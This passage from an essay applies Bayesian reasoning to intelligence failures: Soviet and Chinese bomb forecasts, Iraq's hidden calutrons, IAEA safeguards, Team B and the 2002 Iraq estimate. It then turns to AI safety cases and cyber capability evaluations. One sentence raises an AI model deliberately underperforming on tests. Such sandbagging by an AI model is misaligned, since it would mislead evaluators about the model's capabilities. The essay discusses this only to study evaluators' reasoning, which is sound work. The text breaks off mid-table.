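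The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the debris five days later. The office's analysts were so cut off from this work that they reissued the mid-1953 date on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test (Burr, 2009).

Analysts had little direct evidence about the Soviet programme. According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union had stopped open discussion of atomic energy, built its nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps. So the analysts turned to things they thought they could count, starting with uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore, which Steury defines as at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often held only 1 or 2 per cent. An Anglo-American trust took control of sources elsewhere, and export controls restricted the supply of equipment. Analysts estimated the size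 of Soviet reserves from pre-war geological surveys.

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin and reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month and that the plant would have to distil the calcium to make it pure enough.

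In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and his colleagues looked for an innocent explanation. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. German industry had used more during the war, including about five tons a month for radio valves, but that calcium was only 95 per cent pure. The Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium. Both elements absorb neutrons, so traces of them can stop a reactor.

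Calcium removes the oxygen or fluorine from a uranium compound, leaving the metal. Each atom of uranium requires two atoms of calcium. Uranium has an atomic weight of 238 and calcium 40, so thirty tons of calcium could yield at most 30 × 238/80, or 89 tons of uranium. Real processes use extra calcium and waste some of it, and in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) Lowenhaupt puts the practical yield at 60 tons a month. In mid-1947 a source inside the plant supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were already producing uranium.

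On 1 June 1947 analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two plutonium-producing reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. They then rejected this interpretation because they estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which they judged too little for so large a project. At 60 tons a month, the stock would have lasted about seven months and the reserves another three years. They concluded that the programme was going badly and had produced too little metal for anything more than a very small pilot reactor.

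Either Soviet planners had ordered calcium for uranium they would never have, or they had more uranium than the Americans thought. Lowenhaupt writes that nobody considered the second possibility, and calls this "hubris". Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals by 1946, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of them. If evaluators are sure that a necessary part is missing and then find signs that it is being used, they should check whether it is really missing.

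The analysts had some grounds for their reading. Bitterfeld fell far behind the thirty tons a month it had been ordered to produce, partly because it lacked vacuum pumps and heat-resistant steel. By the end of 1947 it had distilled about 112 tons, perhaps half of it pure enough. The CIA also learned that the highest Soviet authority had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" that summer. But even the purer half was enough to make more than 100 tons of uranium metal. By mid-1949 the plant had distilled enough calcium to make 1,500 tons of metal, while the ore estimate allowed for only a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320. Analysts again relied on the ore estimate, and assumed the Soviets had one reactor when the calcium suggested two.

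Some of the same intelligence officers took the calcium seriously enough to plan sabotage. In 1948, British and American officers prepared to contaminate it with boron rich in its neutron-absorbing isotope. Their agent at Bitterfeld refused to add as much as they needed, and the Soviet test ended the plan.

### What the ore could and could not delay

The low ore estimate was a poor reason to expect a late first bomb, even if it was correct. American analysts assumed that a ton of reactor fuel would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, so at that rate one bomb would require 15 to 30 tons of fuel. A reactor of the size they had in mind needed about 100 tons to fill it. They believed the Soviets had 514 tons of oxide in 1947, which would have been enough to fill it several times.

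A shortage of uranium would have limited the number of Soviet bombs much more than the date of the first. Accordingly, when the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in July 1948, it increased the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but left the date of the first unchanged. Ore supply still influenced forecasts of that date, though. According to Steury, American analysts thought the lack of rich ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists or from spies, and the British Joint Intelligence Committee based its forecast that the first bomb would come in January 1951 mainly on the scarcity of uranium.

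The Americans based the earliest possible date on their own timetable. Their first reactor had started on 2 December 1942, and they tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945, about 31 and a half months later. The same interval from June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". Steury thinks American experience was the wrong guide. Houghton (2013) likewise objects in *The Principal Uncertainty* that many estimates rested solely on American and German experience.

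Yet the American interval fits the Soviet programme closely. The CIA later learned that the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval of thirty-one and a half months gives about 8 August 1949, three weeks before the test. The match is partly coincidence, since espionage saved the Soviets a year or two and poor ore must have slowed them down. But the largest error in the earliest date was the starting point. Analysts thought the Soviets had at most just got a pilot reactor going in June 1947, and by 1949 they had moved their guess to the second half of that year.

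Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress after the Soviet test that the estimate was wrong by only a few months. That was true of his earliest date for a Soviet bomb, but senators had a copy of the estimate, and the date he had given as most probable was wrong by almost four years.

In 1949 American officials also looked for signs that the Soviets had graphite for a reactor, and found none. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. The practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water. In a note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that there were "not even low grade rumors" of the Soviets making or buying graphite of the required purity. The Americans had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but if the Soviets were using only heavy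 water, they could not have had a bomb before mid-1951.

Arneson added that a graphite reactor could not be dismissed, and the first Soviet production reactor, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, did use graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* cites a 1946 meeting at which Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, told Stalin that his team had chosen graphite because it was quicker.

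American analysts already had a clue to this in the calcium specifications. Graphite reactors need much purer uranium than heavy-water reactors do. Engineers who planned to use only heavy water could have accepted cheaper calcium, so the strict specifications made it more likely that the Soviets had chosen graphite. They did not prove it, because American engineers used the same pure metal in both types of reactor. Lowenhaupt later found it odd that nobody had drawn the conclusion.

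He blamed pride for the whole affair, while Steury also points to the analysts' training. Most were scientists and trusted geological data more than an agent's shipping papers. Their office also had other problems to cover, such as the Berlin blockade, and none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 dealt only with Soviet atomic energy. After the test, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, Willard Machle, complained that the estimates of domestic Soviet ore had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

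Forecasts based on the ability of Soviet scientists and engineers, rather than the supply of ore, varied even more. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and estimated in 1945 that they would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that October that they might need six, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The Soviet Union built its first bomb in less than four years.

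### China's test site and the plant at Lanzhou

By the 1960s, US aircraft and satellites could photograph Chinese nuclear sites. The pictures showed a large plant at Lanzhou, begun with Soviet help, for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. In this process, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly, and the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 get through a little faster.

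The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) based its estimate on what could be seen of the Lanzhou plant. The main building seemed large enough to make fuel for reactors, but weapon-grade uranium would take at least twice the floor area. Only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place. The report concluded that the plant could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and probably not before 1968 or 1969. It also considered it "extremely unlikely" that China had another way to enrich uranium in quantity.

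That left plutonium. Analysts had found one small reactor that could produce it, at Baotou in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that a bomb would be ready 18 months to two years after the reactor started. They judged from photographs of construction work that it had probably started in early 1964, and in late 1963 at the earliest. On that timeline, China would have no bomb to test before mid-1965.

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a 325-foot tower in the desert at Lop Nur, with bunkers and places for instruments arranged around it. It was almost certainly a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. A special estimate issued that month, the CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), weighed this against China's apparent lack of plutonium. It judged, on balance and without great confidence, that a test would come after the end of 1964.

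They conceded that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site with no device nearly ready, and they offered two explanations. Lop Nur was so remote that the Chinese might have started early to avoid a last-minute delay. China's weapons programme also often advanced unevenly, with some facilities behind schedule and others larger than the country yet needed. Their main example of a late facility was Lanzhou, so their mistaken view of it led them to rule out one source of bomb material and also helped them explain why a test site might be ready without a bomb.

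The drafters also considered whether China had a hidden reactor. They had photographed about half of the places in China that were geographically suitable for one, and the only operating reactor they found was at Baotou. They had not yet photographed some suitable parts of Sichuan.

No agency formally dissented from the August estimate. Every member of the board concurred except the FBI, which abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction. But Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that Allen Whiting, the China expert in the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued confidently that a test was near, although his bureau concurred with the estimate. In September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, also told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that the weight of American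 evidence pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had a reactor they hadn't discovered.

The State Department prepared for the early date anyway. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might explode a device in the near future. He risked some embarrassment if he was wrong, but without a warning a Chinese test would have come as a greater shock to America's allies in Asia.

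On 15 October the CIA's scientific intelligence office gave up the August judgement and said that a test could come at any time. *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Chamberlain, 1964) reported that Baotou had had enough electric power by March 1963, so its reactor might have started earlier than analysts had assumed. But the office still ruled out Lanzhou because it judged the plant only partly complete.

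China tested its bomb the next day. Air Force scientists analysed the debris and found that the bomb had used uranium-235, so China had not needed plutonium from Baotou or a hidden reactor. The uranium came from Lanzhou. Some American officials took months to accept this. The Defense Intelligence Agency named Lanzhou as the source in November, but *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (CIA, 1965) called it more likely that Lanzhou had only begun the enrichment and that China had finished it with electromagnets.

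More photographs of Sichuan would not have corrected the August estimate. Analysts had known about the Lanzhou plant for years, and had judged its output from its floor area and power supply, neither of which directly showed what the machines inside could do.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Bayes' rule treats an empty search like a failed test. The chance c that the search would have found a hidden source of material, if there was one, takes the place of the elicitation rate s, and p is now the probability, before the search, that the source exists. Further evidence is easiest to add in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose some further evidence then appears that is L times as likely if the source exists as if it does not. The odds that the source exists are now

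[p / (1 − p)] × (1 − c) × L

This assumes that the search never reports a source that isn't there, and that the new evidence doesn't depend on where the analysts searched.

Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance of a hidden source, and a search with an even chance of finding it finds nothing. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the empty search halves them to 0.21, a probability of about 18 per cent. The analysts then learn of a test site, which they judge five times as likely if the source exists as if it doesn't. This raises the odds to 1.07, a probability of about 52 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, as the CIA published no such figures.

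| Chance the search would have found the source | Probability it exists after an empty search | Probability after the test site appears as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 68% |
| 25% | 24% | 62% |
| 50% | 18% | 52% |
| 75% | 10% | 35% |
| 90% | 4% | 18% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 2% |

An analyst who has searched half the country and found nothing should therefore still consider the source more than half as likely as before. A search with a 90 per cent chance of success is much stronger evidence, but finding a single readied test site raises the probability back to 18 per cent, the same as after searching half the country.

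The value of c depends on how likely the reactor is to be in the photographed areas and how reliably an analyst would recognise it, not just on how much of the country was photographed. If half the country was photographed, the chance that the reactor is in that half is 80 per cent, and an analyst recognises a reactor in a photograph nine times in ten, c is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If the reactor is more likely to be in an unphotographed area such as Sichuan, c may be well under half. Photographing the same places again would not reveal a reactor in the places that the aircraft and satellites had missed.

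L is harder to estimate, and the August arguments about remoteness and uneven progress were in effect arguments about L. If China often built things long before it needed them, a test site without a bomb would be less surprising and L would be lower. With an L of 2, the test site exactly cancels the half-effective search and the probability returns to 30 per cent. With an L of 10, it reaches 68 per cent. Analysts could reasonably disagree about L, but they needed to decide how surprising the site would be if China had no material, and calling it incongruous and listing possible explanations did not settle that.

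The same calculation needs to cover every route to a bomb. In August 1964 China might have had a hidden reactor, an earlier start at Baotou, a better plant at Lanzhou, or material from abroad. If analysts had given each route only a 5 per cent chance and treated them as independent, the chance that at least one was real would have been about 19 per cent. Evidence of a test site, if five times as likely when China had material as when it did not, would have raised that to about 53 per cent. Analysts could therefore have judged each route unlikely on its own and still had reason to expect a test. They would also have had reason to look again at Lanzhou, because the test site raised the probability of all four routes.

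The same reasoning applies to Bitterfeld. Suppose an analyst in 1947 was 90 per cent sure that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and that an order for 30 tons of distilled calcium a month was 50 per cent likely if uranium was plentiful and 5 per cent likely if it was scarce. The order should have cut the analyst's confidence in the shortage from 90 per cent to about 47. Only someone already certain of the shortage could have seen the order and remained just as confident. By rejecting the calcium evidence because it did not fit the ore estimate, the analysts treated a rough geological guess as a certainty.

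### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. The IAEA is the United Nations body that checks such promises, and its checks are called safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers to find and destroy whatever Iraq had built.

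In late June 1991 a team of inspectors arrived at a military site near Fallujah as lorries were leaving by another exit. They chased the lorries and photographed their loads while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The loads included parts of very large electromagnets. In July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium with calutrons.

A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam in a magnetic field. Atoms that have passed through the same voltage follow a curve whose radius is proportional to the square root of their mass. Uranium-238 therefore follows a curve about 0.64 per cent wider than uranium-235 does. If the radius is one metre, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and separate pockets can collect them.

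American engineers had used electromagnetic separators called calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They stopped enriching uranium this way soon after the war because it used huge amounts of electricity and labour for little output, and the government later declassified much of the design. Export controls concentrated on equipment for newer methods. In 1965 American intelligence wrongly guessed that China had used electromagnetic enrichment, but by the 1980s most experts assumed that no government would choose such a wasteful method.

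The old method had advantages for Iraq. Iraqi engineers could read about it in open literature and make many of the parts in Iraq, and their imports attracted less attention than orders for centrifuge parts would have. They cared more about secrecy than about cost per gram. They had so far made only small amounts of enriched uranium, well short of weapon grade, but they were building production plants and also had a smaller centrifuge programme.

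The IAEA had inspected Iraq regularly before the war and found nothing wrong. Under its standard agreement, a state declared its nuclear material and the facilities that held it. Inspectors compared the state's records with what they could count and measure, and used seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. In practice, they went to the declared facilities. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, they checked reactor fuel in some buildings while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enrichment in others.

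The inspectors' counts were accurate and useful for checking whether Iraq had diverted the fuel it had declared. But their search had almost no chance of finding a separate supply, just as the parents could count the stepladders in the garage every month without learning about the one behind the kitchen door. For that question, the search belongs in the top row of the table, where finding nothing is not evidence of absence.

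Even when inspectors counted declared fuel accurately, they learned little about what would happen to it in the following months. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to finish a bomb before inspectors could stop it. Allied bombing interrupted the work early in 1991.

### From declared material to whole states

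The standard agreement had always required states to declare all their nuclear material and gave the IAEA the right to request special inspections. After Iraq, the agency's governing board confirmed in 1992 that this right extended to undeclared places. But inspectors still needed a reason to name a place, and a state could refuse. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty.

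Inspectors had become suspicious of North Korea because of a chemical discrepancy. North Korea had declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency analysed samples from the plant and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. Unlike a count of declared fuel, this test could reveal activity that North Korea had left out of its declaration.

The agency then began a review of its methods, called Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts this agreement must tell the IAEA much more, including details of its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces and test microscopic particles, which may show that a building was used to enrich uranium even after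 the machines have gone. They also compare a state's reports with satellite pictures, trade data and published research.

These changes raise c, the chance of finding a hidden programme if one exists. They also bring different kinds of evidence together in one assessment. An unexplained purchase like the Bitterfeld calcium now gives inspectors a reason to ask whether a state's declaration is complete. Analysts at the agency list the technically plausible ways a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, and plan their checks to cover them. The list depends on the analysts' judgement, and in 1990 many would have left out calutrons.

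The IAEA's published conclusions reflect the change in its methods. For a state that has only the standard agreement, the agency normally confirms that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state that also has the protocol in force, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To reach this broader conclusion, it must have found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

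The broader conclusion still rests partly on a search that found nothing, and readers would need an estimate of c to know how much weight to give it. c is hard to estimate because a small enrichment plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can test parts of their system, for example by sending laboratories samples of known composition, but they can't test the whole system by hiding secret programmes in many countries and counting how many they find.

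Adopting the protocol is voluntary, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Refusal proves little, though, because governments also refuse over cost, sovereignty or bargaining. The shock of 1991 made some analysts quicker to suspect hidden programmes, and in 2002 and 2003 American and British officials took Iraq's lack of visible weapons as a sign that it was hiding them.

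## The opposite error of reading missing evidence as concealment

Analysts who have missed a hidden weapon tend to search harder for the next one, and some stop accepting that there may be nothing to find. They then treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the adversary has hidden the weapon well. American analysts reasoned this way in 1976 about the Soviet Union's ability to detect submarines and in 2002 about Iraq's weapons, and the mistake about Iraq helped to justify a war.

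### Team B and the Soviet submarine detector

In 1976 the head of American intelligence gave outside experts, called Team B, the data behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and asked whether the estimates were too mild. The historian Richard Pipes led the group. Its members were chosen because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, and they had at most twelve weeks to do the work.

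Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), since declassified, includes a short paper on whether the Soviet Union could find American missile submarines at sea. The United States counted on those submarines to survive a first strike and retaliate. In 1975, U.S. intelligence agencies had written that the Soviets had "little potential" to detect or track them in the open ocean within ten years, but admitted that they knew too little about Soviet research. Much of that research was on non-acoustic methods, which detect submarines by something other than sound, such as their magnetism or wake.

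Team B assumed that Soviet leaders gave the problem very high priority, and it dated their major commitment to non-acoustic research to the mid-1960s. Given the scale of this effort, it wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some non-acoustic systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

At this point, Team B did not consider the simpler explanation that the research had not worked. Heavy spending shows that a government wants something, but it is much weaker evidence that the government has succeeded in getting it. The forecast of further deployments was also hard to refute because it already allowed for systems that nobody had seen.

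A working detector should have left some traces. Finding a submarine is useful only if something can then attack it, so Soviet crews would probably have practised for such attacks, and American submariners might have noticed ships or aircraft turning up near them too often. Team B could have listed such signs and asked whether anyone had seen them. It did sensibly call for neutral scientists to review the evidence, much of which the US Navy kept under strict control.

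Team B had a stronger case against the ten-year forecast. The agencies did not understand the Soviet research programme, so they should not have been almost certain that it would fail for a decade, and Team B was right that the chance of success was "not zero". That was a reason for the agencies to be less sure about the future, but it was not evidence that the Soviets had already deployed a secret system. Nothing revealed since then shows that they could threaten the submarine fleet in the open ocean. The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later judged that virtually all of the group's criticisms of the official estimates had proved wrong.

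### Iraq and the lesson of 1991

In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. The following summer inspectors found the calutrons, and the agencies learned that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought.

For about ten years they drew a fairly careful lesson from this. In 1997 a joint committee on atomic intelligence repeated its estimate that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. It added that it had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its weapons program, and could not be certain whether that period had begun. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps toward doing so. Then in March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges.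 During 2002 analysts began to worry that they might be surprised again, as they had been in 1991.

That October the agencies issued a national estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They believed they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of its "vigorous denial and deception", and cited the revelations after the Gulf War as proof of how much Iraq could hide. They admitted they had little specific information on the chemical stockpile, but put it at 100 to 500 tons.

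The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such stockpiles. President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to find out why the intelligence community had been, in the commission's words, "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's report, accepts that the agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for stocks it had once declared. But it says analysts came to presume that Iraq had the weapons, demanded proof that it did not, and read evidence against their view as more evidence of hiding.

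The aluminium tubes had the same dimensions and metal as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, but CIA analysts called this a probable cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour.

Intelligence officers treated other evidence the same way. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, and the officers took this for disinformation. An informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile factories for germ weapons. When photographs from 2001 contradicted it, analysts attributed the mismatch to Iraqi deception. His story also affected the estimate of chemical weapons. One senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming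 to believe that Iraq had little chemical programme left. They changed their minds because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that they could not imagine having concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme without word from a reliable and very well-placed source. In 2001 the CIA had only a handful of Iraqi agents of any kind, so the analysts had set a standard of proof that their own agency had almost no chance of meeting.

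The Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and questioned captured officials. According to its *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam Hussein was surprised by how thorough the first inspections were, and in July 1991 he ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq kept no proper record of the destruction, and officials went on hiding documents and enrichment equipment until 1995. The analysts were right that Iraq had deceived the inspectors for years, but its records would have had gaps whether it had kept the weapons or secretly destroyed them.

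RFE/RL reported that, according to the survey group, Saddam also left the question open, mainly to deter Iran, and that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. The commission doubted that analysts would have guessed all this even if they had tried, but it blamed them for not raising the possibility and for not telling their readers how little evidence they had.

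The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association pointed out that it dealt only with the failure of intelligence and left out the failure of policy. Its findings do not establish to what extent better intelligence would have changed the decision to invade.

### When a lack of evidence means something

In the estimates of China's bomb, the weight of an empty search depended on c, the chance that the search would have found the capability if it was there. To deal with deception, an analyst needs one more number. Let f be the chance of seeing something that looks like evidence when the capability is absent. By Bayes' rule, seeing nothing multiplies the odds that the capability exists by

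(1 − c) / (1 − f)

An adversary that hides well makes c smaller. If it looks exactly like an innocent country, c equals f, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Good concealment can therefore make an empty search uninformative, but can't turn it into evidence of guilt.

Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a country is hiding weapons. She expects to see signs of them 30 per cent of the time if it is, and misleading signs 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. Seeing nothing should lower her confidence to about 76 per cent. She may reasonably remain suspicious, but finding nothing gives her no reason to become more suspicious.

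Silence is evidence of a secret only when f is larger than c, which happens when an innocent country would show more than a guilty one. Physicists normally publish their work, so when the Soviet Union stopped open discussion of atomic energy in the 1940s, the missing papers were a reason to suspect a secret project. Anyone who argues this way about another country has to say what an innocent country would have shown.

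The two errors in this history come from misjudging c in opposite directions. Before 1991 inspectors and analysts counted an empty search in Iraq's favour, though it could hardly have found anything. In 2002 they gave almost no weight to any evidence in Iraq's favour. Missing evidence should count against a capability in proportion to how likely somebody was to have seen that evidence if the capability existed. *Regime Strategic Intent* applies this rule to two kinds of missing evidence. Saddam kept control of such weapons away from the normal ministries, so their absence from routine paperwork meant little. But if he had them, their absence from military units and war plans when an invasion was imminent "would be hard to explain".

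Analysts also need to know how hard they have been looking before they draw conclusions from a change in what they see. American satellites took more than twice as many pictures of suspected Iraqi weapons sites in 2002 as in 2001. The analysts who studied the pictures did not know this, so when they saw more lorries at ammunition depots, they thought Iraqi activity had increased.

Anyone who believes that an adversary is hiding a capability should have to name an observation that would count against that belief. The State Department's intelligence bureau did something like this with the tubes. A government secretly building centrifuges would probably buy the parts discreetly, but Iraq had paid unusually little attention to secrecy. The bureau cited this in its dissent from the 2002 estimate as one reason for thinking the tubes were for artillery rockets. After the war, Jaafar Dhia Jaafar,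 who had run Iraq's enrichment programme before 1991, told interrogators that rockets would have been a poor cover story because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

Without such a rule, no observation can end the suspicion. If the parents count the pills every morning and never find one missing, they can still suspect that their son is swapping them for sweets. That suspicion is reasonable if they then check the pills. But if the pills are real and they conclude that he must have put them back, they are no longer testing their suspicion. An evaluator makes the same mistake by taking every failure of an AI model as proof that the model is deliberately underperforming.

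### The costs of being wrong

People who err on the side of suspicion usually defend it by pointing to the stakes, and for catastrophic threats this is a strong argument, because a missed threat costs far more than a false alarm. The difference in cost tells a decision-maker how much doubt to tolerate. Let M be the loss that a response would prevent if the threat is real, F the loss it would cause if the threat is not, and p the probability that the threat is real. The response is worth making when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

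p > F / (F + M)

Acting is worthwhile when the probability is above 1 per cent if M is 99 times F, or above 25 per cent if M is three times F.

The threshold depends on the response, and a country facing one threat may have several responses to choose from. Sending inspectors back to Iraq did little harm, so a small chance of hidden weapons was enough to justify it. An invasion was certain to kill people and could not be undone when no weapons were found. Holding back an AI model for another month of tests is more like the inspections, because the developer can still release it later. Weak evidence can justify steps that do little harm and can be reversed, and these steps often produce better evidence for deciding on more drastic ones.

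People can imagine any number of hidden threats, and money spent on one is not available for the others, so governments cannot act on every suspicion. The formula seems to require them to when a catastrophe is bad enough for M to outweigh everything else. Drastic responses can also cause catastrophes themselves. And if governments raise the alarm too often, people stop believing them, which makes a real warning less useful.

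High stakes can justify acting on a less probable threat, but they don't make the threat more probable. The 2002 estimate confused the two. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. Their reason was humane, but they didn't tell readers they had made this adjustment, so readers could easily have allowed for the danger to the troops a second time when deciding what to do. The CIA's counterterrorism staff handled this better in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which they openly described as an aggressive attempt to connect the dots.

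The choice of reviewers can also introduce suspicion. The commission wanted official teams of contrarians, but it criticised the Team B exercise for allowing dissent only in favour of a harder line. A second team that is allowed to argue only that the threat is worse will never discover that the first team overstated it.

### Proving a negative

A common objection to all demands for evidence of absence is that nobody can prove a negative. Iraq could open a thousand buildings, and its accusers could always name another. On this view, a government or regulator that insists on proof that a danger does not exist will block everything, because no amount of evidence will be enough.

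Iraq's experience gives the objection some force. Iraq had destroyed its weapons but could not prove it. One of Saddam's advisers later compared the harm from destroying them without documentation to the harm from invading Kuwait. A Brookings essay written after the invasion of Iraq asks whether American opinion would change at all if a hundred people inside Iran said the country had no nuclear weapons programme, and its author plainly expects that it would not.

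But the objection applies mainly to claims without limits. Nobody can show that a four-year-old will never get hold of a bottle of pills, but his parents can check whether he can reach this shelf with the furniture now in the kitchen, and check again when he has grown. When a claim names the capability, the scale, the place and the period, people know where to look and what they would expect to find.

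In 2002, the claim that Iraq had no weapons programme was close to untestable, but it was much easier to test whether Iraq had an enrichment plant that could supply two bombs a year. The American agencies agreed that such a plant would need about 25,000 centrifuges if Iraq built them from tubes of the size it was trying to buy. It would also need a large building, a power supply, magnets and balancing machines, all of which inspectors can look for. When inspectors returned in the autumn of 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated the still narrower question of what the tubes were for. It concluded before the war that they were probably for rockets, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

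No number of limited findings can prove that a country is harmless. An inspector who has ruled out a plant with 25,000 centrifuges could still have missed a few vials of anthrax in a refrigerator. Decision-makers are left with a probability, which they have to weigh against the consequences of acting and of not acting.

Policymakers may still decide to put the burden of proof on the suspect. American policy put it on Iraq, and a regulator might refuse to approve a product until its maker shows that it is safe. The commission objected to intelligence analysts using the same rule to estimate what was true. A maker's failure to prove that a product is safe may be a good reason to withhold approval, but it is weak evidence that the product is dangerous if the maker has not yet had a fair chance to test it. A regulator who sets such a rule should state in advance what evidence would satisfy it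 and check that an honest applicant could produce that evidence.

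## Breaking an AI threat into parts that can be tested

Even after a regulator has stated what evidence would be enough, it still needs the developer to set out its reasoning so that others can look for weak steps. Engineers in other industries do this with safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers now maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until they take it out of service.

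An inability safety case argues that a system could not do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, asked developers to write out the argument they had been leaving implicit in low test scores.

### From a threat to a test score

In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues wrote a safety case covering cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed, and break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence.

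The method uses two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it, and fails if the list of parts is incomplete. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar testable one, and fails if the two turn out not to be equivalent. Each step comes with a side claim that justifies it and a list of "defeaters", which are reasons the step might fail anyway.

The first step divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, because "novel" includes any attack nobody has thought of, but evaluators cannot test for those. Instead, the developer promises to watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that the harm may come faster than anyone can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. If the company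 has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them.

Conventional attacks are easier to list. Each risk model specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise looks for and exploits flaws in the software of critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable class of attacker.

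Evaluators can't test that on a real power grid, so they use two sets of capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only web search.

They then choose the settings for the test. People can attempt the exercises with the model's help, or the model can work as an agent, alone or with occasional hints. A developer may need to test both, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent that does better than he would by typing questions into a chat window. The branch ends in a result that anyone can check against the records.

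| Step | Claim in the example | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
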